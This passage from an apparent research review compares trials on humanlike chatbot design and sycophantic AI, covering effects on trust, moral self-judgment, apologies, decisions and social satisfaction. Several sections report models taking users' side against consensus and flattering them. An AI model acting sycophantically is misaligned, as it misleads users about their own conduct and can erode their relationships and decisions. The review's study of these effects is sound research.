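Kirk and colleagues studied only British adults, and most other trials recruit Americans. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, studied people in ten countries, in their own languages. They first had 1,100 participants chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 75% chose one of the two points nearest "conscious" on a five-point scale. But when asked to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote instead about the flow of the conversation, how well the chatbot took their point of view and how quickly it replied. Much of the high rating may therefore come from asking about consciousness directly.

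The researchers used these comments to design an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They independently varied the chatbot's presentation and its sociability. It had either a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times, or a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. It was also either warm and empathetic, with friendly follow-up questions, or factual in tone.

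Each change raised the chatbot's "humanlike" rating by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the two together raised it by 0.39, so their effects added up. Ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness didn't change significantly, a difference that averaging all the ratings into one score would have hidden.

Participants then played a trust game, a type of game in which a player decides how many points to give a partner, who may return a share of the proceeds. People entrusted nearly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which shows whether the data can exclude an effect of a chosen size. The test excluded a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which makes this null result more informative than most. Engagement rose by 0.25 standard deviations, though some of the extra messages may be answers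 to the sociable chatbot's questions.

The trust result is consistent with the population quiz, in which taking advice was associated with perceived intelligence but not with perceived consciousness. We should not expect a design to increase deference if it leaves perceived competence unchanged. However, the game tests deference only indirectly, because handing over points depends on whether users expect the chatbot to be generous, and a chatbot can be generous without giving good advice about tenancy law.

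Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mainly emphasize differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased engagement, self-reported trust and the sense that the AI was a friend. In Japan, humanlike presentation without the sociability reduced trust and friendliness. These results could reflect culture or chance. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and six countries, six outcomes and three comparisons for each make 108 comparisons, about five of which would reach significance by chance alone. The researchers call the country results exploratory. They are less careful when they write that the design raised anthropomorphism "across all sampled countries", since the effect on the humanlike rating was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

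### Models that take the user's side

A chatbot can sound like a machine and still tell users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how this affects people. They first gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

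In two of their experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either defended or criticised their conduct. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants in all three experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
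|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style of reply also varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These differences are between people who received approval and people who received criticism. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Among those who received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approving ones.

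The first experiment separated what the reply said from how human it sounded. Neither a warm, personal style nor a label saying who wrote the reply significantly changed how right people felt or whether they would make amends. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, so perceived authority may matter more than perceived friendliness.

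It is harder to say how much of the effect comes from sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same title, report that they instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.04-point gap could arise because approval raised people's confidence, because condemnation lowered it, or both. The researchers left out a neutral version because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. They also did not establish who had been at fault in the real disputes, so the condemning chatbot may have been assigned to some participants who had behaved well, and for them an apology would not have been an improvement. The experiment does establish that people's view of their own conduct shifts towards the verdict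 they are given, which is a kind of deference even when they wanted that verdict.

"Dependence" in the title refers to participants' stated willingness to use the model again, which was 13% higher after approval. None of the three experiments measured whether participants felt distressed without the chatbot.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot, which they built by using a second step to remove approving language from each reply. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal situations, such as a plan to end a friendship, chosen because approval might do some harm.

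Against this neutral baseline, the effects were small. People usually preferred friends and family to the AI as a source of advice, and the sycophantic version narrowed that preference by 0.37 points out of 7, or 0.19 standard deviations. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt as well understood by them and were no less intellectually humble. In another study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other party in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one. That study measured blame, not willingness to apologise, but it suggests that the critical chatbot produced a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

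*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions people made with and without first chatting with a model. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with an extra-sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision. The ordinary model offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although simply absorbing the model's arguments should have pushed them further apart. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the result, 82% expected the opposite.

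Conlon and Schwardmann think that people discount the flattery they have come to expect and keep the information. An improvement of 0.12 standard deviations in accuracy on questions with a right answer supports this explanation. The extra-sycophantic model weakened the convergence but did not push people further apart than having no chat. These results don't show that users judged independently, because two people with opposite hunches would also converge if they both deferred to a chatbot and adopted the same figure. It is also easier to discount praise for an investment plan than praise for your side of a family quarrel, although the convergence was no weaker in this experiment's moral decisions than in the rest.

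The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether people want sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it understood them best or was easy to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary model was already sycophantic, so people may like approval up to a point and dislike it when it is excessive, as they did with relationship-seeking in the dose experiment.

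### Comparing the effects

The trials used different scales, but dividing each difference by the full range of its scale gives a rough comparison.

| Trial | Exposure | What differed | Effect, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | One conversation | Approval or condemnation | Feeling in the right: 17% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 conversations in four weeks | Relationship-seeking or avoiding | AI as a friend: 14%; sadness at parting: 6% |
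| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | One conversation | Most or least humanlike design | Seeming humanlike: 10% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in three weeks | Sycophantic or neutral | Preference for human advisers: 6% |

Longer exposure was not associated with larger effects. Effect size depended more on how much the two chatbots differed, and on whether the question was about the chatbot or the participant's own life. Participants readily described a chatbot differently when it behaved differently, which is partly accurate reporting. Their health, the time they spent with friends and the points they would stake on the chatbot hardly changed.

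The null results from the trust game and the health measures rule out effects of any practical size for the average participant, but the null result from the over-reliance task does not. Averages can also hide rare effects. If a warm model made one person in 200 seriously dependent and did not affect the rest, a trial with 400 people at each dose would include about two such people per group, too few to noticeably change the group's average.

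### Expectations, pay and chosen use

Unlike participants in a drug trial, who can take a pill without knowing whether it is real, people who talk to a chatbot for a month will notice its manner. They may then guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. How much they notice depends on how researchers ask. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots on sycophancy scored the sycophantic ones 2.3 standard deviations higher than the others. Yet participants in the *Science* experiments called the approving and critical chatbots objective equally often, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a problem-solving experiment in which users mostly overlooked the sycophancy, and one blamed their own uninformed questions for the poor result.

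In its account, Stanford infers that users could not tell when the AI was being too agreeable. Another explanation is that people who believe they are in the right see agreement as objective. Either way, a questionnaire with many questions about flattery or friendship may alert participants to something they would otherwise not have noticed. Measures of behaviour are less prone to this problem. They also showed weaker effects than ratings did in the trials of warmth, humanlike design and personalisation. There was no overall difference in farewells and none in the trust game, and the difference in the number of disclosures counted was uncertain. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and donations from a £5 bonus with the AI. These discussions would test deference more directly, but the team has reserved the results for a separate paper.

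Paying participants changes who stays in a trial. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $4 bonus, and 90% of those who started finished all five days. Kirk and colleagues retained 91% for a month. Such low dropout protects the comparison between groups, but it prevents researchers from seeing whether people come back when nobody pays them, which is the behaviour that matters most outside a trial. People who find a gushing chatbot tiresome would normally close the app, but in a trial they keep returning, and their indifference lowers the average. Participants who would otherwise talk for hours also have to stop after ten minutes.

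A paid trial can therefore underestimate the effect on people who would choose a warm chatbot, while still giving a fair estimate of what happens when a company makes every user's chatbot warmer. Participants in the trial also talk about an assigned topic instead of coming to the chatbot for their own reasons. Someone who picks "career" from a menu may have no pressing worry about work, whereas the tenant opened her chatbot because she had a form to send.

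Companies could run a more realistic experiment because they already set their chatbots' default behavior. A company could randomly assign some consenting adult users a less relationship-seeking default, let them change it and chat as much as they liked, and survey all participants after six months. It would have to compare people by the default they first received, even if they later switched, because grouping them by the chatbot they chose would mix its effects with existing differences between users.
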